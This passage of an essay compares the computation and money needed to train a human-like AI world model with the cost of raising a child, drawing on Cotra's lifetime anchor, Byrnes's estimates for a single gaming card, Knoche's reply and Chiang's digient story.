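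Meta's researchers also gave V-JEPA 2 some experience of action, using only 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. The model could then plan how to pick up and move objects with an arm in laboratories it had never seen. This gives some hope that cheap video can replace most of the expensive practice, though moving objects is a small part of what a child learns to do.

Training a program can take much less calendar time than raising a child. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021) bases its estimate on AlphaStar, which used 10²³ FLOP in 14 days. At that rate, a lifetime's computation would take 140 days, or 30 years of experience at about 80 times normal speed. Today a cluster of 16,000 data-centre chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish in about 43 hours.

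This assumes that the learning algorithm can run in parallel on thousands of chips, and that the experience arrives fast enough to keep them busy. Byrnes thinks the brain's algorithm could run this way, because neurons are so slow that the brain must do a huge number of things at once.

### The lifetime anchor

Cotra tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, which she defined as one that could raise the world's economic growth from about 3% to about 30% a year. Nobody had trained one, so she used several biological quantities as starting points. One of them, the lifetime anchor, is the computation a brain does while a child grows into an adult.

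The estimate needs only two numbers. The first comes from Carlsmith's *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, and counts signals passing through synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a signal passes through each about 0.1 to 2 times a second, which gives 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals per second. How many operations one signal is worth is uncertain, and Cotra settled on 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the whole brain. The second number is the time a person takes to become fully productive, which she put at 10⁹ seconds. Multiplying them gives:

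10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra didn't expect engineers to match the brain's efficiency. If the lifetime anchor was the right starting point, she thought there was a 50% chance that 1,000 times as much computation, or 10²⁷ FLOP, would be enough. Her reasons included how much data existing models needed and that people usually build things less efficiently than nature does. Babies may also inherit useful expectations that a machine would have to learn.

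Byrnes rejects the second reason because the 10¹⁵ figure already describes the work in computer operations, so adding a penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. Byrnes thinks the true requirement could be well below 10²⁴. A laptop multiplies two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Likewise, some groups of neurons only produce a regular rhythm, and a program could replace thirty such neurons with one line of code for a sine wave.

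#### What 10²⁴ operations cost

In 2019, according to Cotra's figures, 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $10 million. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in training. At that rate, one H100 would need about 694,000 hours to do 10²⁴ FLOP. If it rents for $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $1.7 million.

The United States Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income married couple would spend $233,610 raising a child born in 2015 to the age of 17, or roughly $325,000 at today's prices. The estimate covers housing, food, childcare and other expenses, but not university or the parents' own time. A lifetime's computation therefore costs about five times as much as the official estimate for raising a child.

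The result changes if somebody has to pay for the parents' time. In the Human Centered episode, Chiang says that it takes "several hundred thousand hours of effort" to make a person, and that employers benefit from this work without paying for it. He gives no breakdown. One adult's attention for every waking hour of twenty years is 117,000 hours, so his figure must sometimes count several people's time at once. Teenagers need much less attention than that, and teachers split their time among a whole class. But even 117,000 hours at $15 an hour would cost $1.75 million, about the same as the computation.

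Training a machine also takes people's attention. If each of the million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 took a minute, they would add up to about 17,000 hours. The text that language models learn from took far longer to write. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. At one word a second, close to the typing speed Cotra uses, writing them would take 3 billion hours, the waking time of 26,000 people from birth to age 20. Some of the text is duplicated or machine-made, so the real figure is lower. Like the employers in Chiang's example, AI companies mostly didn't pay for this work. If they had had to, training a language model would have cost far more than raising a child.

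#### Training runs beyond a lifetime

Several training runs have passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, or 38 lifetimes. The research group Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, or 500 lifetimes. The newest models may have passed Cotra's 10²⁷. If a model used all of Patel's 5 trillion parameters on each of 100 trillion tokens, its training would take 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though most large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

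With the methods companies have used, as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime isn't enough to train a human-like world model. GPT-6 Astra was presumably trained with far more, but it is still much worse than people at understanding social situations in ordinary video.

These runs don't prove that such a model requires more than 10²⁴ FLOP. If Cotra's estimate of the brain's computation is right, every adult has acquired one with about that amount. Rich companies could already have afforded such a run in 2020 but had produced nothing transformative, which Cotra considered strong evidence against the lifetime anchor. Byrnes replies that they couldn't run an algorithm nobody had discovered. The companies were also training their models on far more subjects than one childhood covers.

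Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast and relied more on estimates based on scaling up existing neural networks, which had medians between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP. At today's prices, even 10³¹ FLOP would cost $17 trillion. Her overall forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with predicting the success of larger models but says that the date no longer seems plausible. Her larger compute estimates may have been too high, or algorithms may have improved faster than she expected.

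### Which parts of an upbringing a machine can skip

Even if a machine needs 117,000 hours of experience, it can avoid much of what makes those hours expensive for a child.

A thousand robots that share one network could collect 117,000 hours of experience in five days by working in parallel. This works well when the lessons are independent, such as how a thousand different objects fall. But the robots would mostly have the same experiences in their first hour. Gopnik points out that children choose what to explore based on what they have just learned, so a later lesson may depend on an earlier one. Robots that pool what they learn every few minutes can follow such a sequence too, but they can't do all its steps at once.

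Simulated experience can also run faster than real time, as it does for digients during their first week and for the Dreamer agents. But people's reactions, such as a friend's disappointment, are harder to simulate than solid objects.

Other machines might take the friend's role. Ana tells the company that a large enough population of digients could raise itself at high speed without human help, though she is far from sure it would produce a genius. The nearest real example is the small driving network whose copies practised with one another but needed half an hour of human driving to learn to drive like people. Similarly, machines might work out among themselves how to cooperate but still have to learn from people what people find rude.

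A learner can also get a lot from text, because the writers have already had the experience. Someone with a recipe, for example, can bake a cake without first ruining several. Chiang and Stinson both doubt that text is enough. Chiang says that words refer to objects and people, which a model trained only on text has never encountered, and Stinson gives the example of learning the word "cup" by drinking. Blind children's grasp of words such as "look" suggests that language can make up for some missing experience, though these children also learn through touch and from their families. Developers don't have to settle whether text is enough, because they can add video and a little robot practice to it.

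Byrnes expects most of the experience to come from sources such as books, YouTube and virtual worlds, with comparatively little handling of real objects at the end of training. People who have spent their lives in the real world quickly learn to move around in virtual reality, and Byrnes thinks the reverse should work too.

The biggest saving comes from copying a trained model, which takes minutes, whereas every child has to be raised from the start. If training cost as much as raising 10,000 children, or about $3.3 billion, the cost spread over a million copies would be $3,300 each. Each copy would still have to learn about its own workplace and anything that happened after training.

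Ana's concern is that every copy of Jax would remember having lived a lifetime and would deserve some respect, which the company can't give. The company agrees that there is a conflict, since it wants products and has no use for employees who think of themselves as persons. Chiang doesn't apply this concern to existing AI, which he compares in the podcast to a thermostat.

### Time with people

Live interaction with people is the hardest part to speed up. A child may hear 100 million words by the age of 13, which would take about 11,000 hours to say at 2.5 words a second. One teacher speaking for eight hours a day would need nearly four years. A million people speaking at once could say them in 40 seconds, but none of them would know what the learner had misunderstood a moment ago or find out whether it kept a promise it made last month.

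Cotra has a way of expressing this in numbers. The effective horizon of a task is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Her formula is:

training computation = F × H × N

F is the computation the model does per second of experience, H is the horizon (how many seconds a task takes to give useful feedback), and N is the number of horizons the model has to learn from. In her estimates, N grows with the model's size. H is 1 if feedback takes a second and about 32 million if it takes a year, so learning from the same number of horizons takes about 32 million times as much computation when feedback takes a year. The difference in horizons is the main reason her estimates for neural networks range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

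A lesson that involves people, such as whether advice about a marriage was good or how to bring up a child, may also take a year of calendar time, however fast the chips are. But a model may not have to learn such things only from their final results. Cotra thinks a customer-service model could learn most of its job from feedback on a sentence or two, because the right reply rarely depends on how the whole call ends. People also learn about marriage from expressions, arguments and other people's stories, without waiting to see how every marriage turns out.

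Developers also have to find out whether their design works. In the Human Centered episode, Chiang asks how long they would have to raise each new version of a digital creature before they could tell whether it was cleverer than the last. Gopnik answers that it would probably take a long time. Early comparisons could mislead them, since a chimpanzee produces as much food as it eats by the age of seven, and a newborn human seems less promising than a newborn foal. If each test took ten years of human company, testing twenty versions one after another would take two centuries.

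Byrnes expects developers to need only one or two full-length runs, because they can learn most of what they need from smaller experiments. OpenAI apparently trained the full-sized GPT-3 only once, after using smaller models to choose its settings. That worked because loss changes predictably with model size. Nobody knows whether a few months of an artificial childhood would predict the result of twenty years as reliably, and Gopnik's comparison with chimpanzees suggests it might not.

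### One gaming card or thousands

Byrnes gives the lowest estimate, estimating that a better algorithm than today's could train from scratch to human-level intelligence on about one consumer gaming card. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* narrows Carlsmith's range for signals through synapses to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ a second, and takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very cautious upper limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second and has 24 GB of memory, enough for the 12.5 GB that Byrnes thinks a brain has learned.

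Training on a card that only just matches a brain's speed would take about as long as a child takes to grow up. Over twenty years, the card would use about 79,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus $2,000 for the card, training would cost about $14,000, or 4% of what the American couple spends on raising a child. The card probably wouldn't last that long, but replacements would get cheaper. Byrnes expects a well-written program to be faster than this because it wouldn't have to simulate the brain in detail, just as a laptop can do arithmetic without simulating a calculator's transistors.

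One objection is that the card reaches its top speed only on large, regular blocks of arithmetic. Most of the brain's synapses are silent at any moment, and a program that imitated this pattern might run much more slowly. The memory estimate is also open to doubt. If each of 100 trillion synapses needs one byte, the total is 100,000 GB, about 4,000 times what the card holds. Byrnes answers that most of those bytes would hold nothing the person had learned, but a learner may need spare capacity while learning, even if the final result is small.

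Knoche replied to Byrnes in June 2026 that training would probably take at least a thousand times as much computation as the best consumer card can provide. The methods that most improve sample efficiency, such as planning inside a world model and going back over old experience, nearly all use more computation for each real example. Knoche accepts that the finished model might run on one card. If the estimate means a thousand cards running for twenty years, training would cost about $14 million, as much as raising 43 children. The official figure for one child falls between the two estimates, but neither is precise enough for that to mean much. Both amounts are small for a large company. The disagreement matters more to governments that hope to control AI by controlling chips, since they could track a large data centre but not every gaming computer.

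Others think it is too early to estimate the cost. According to Knoche, the writer Yarrow Bouchard sees the gap in sample efficiency as a sign that human-level AI is not near, because nobody knows how to close it. On this view, we can't say what a human-like world model would cost to train because the technology it needs hasn't been invented. Chiang has a similar doubt. He told Crockett that parents teach children to imagine how somebody else would feel, and that we have no idea how to build a machine that can do this.

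Byrnes agrees that an idea is missing but thinks we can still estimate the computation required, because the brain already runs the unknown algorithm and we can roughly count the brain's operations. This count puts a limit on the computation but doesn't predict when anyone will find the algorithm. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes estimates that once somebody understands how the algorithm works, it will take three to six years to turn it into polished software that runs on large clusters, judging by how long this took with neural networks in the 2010s.
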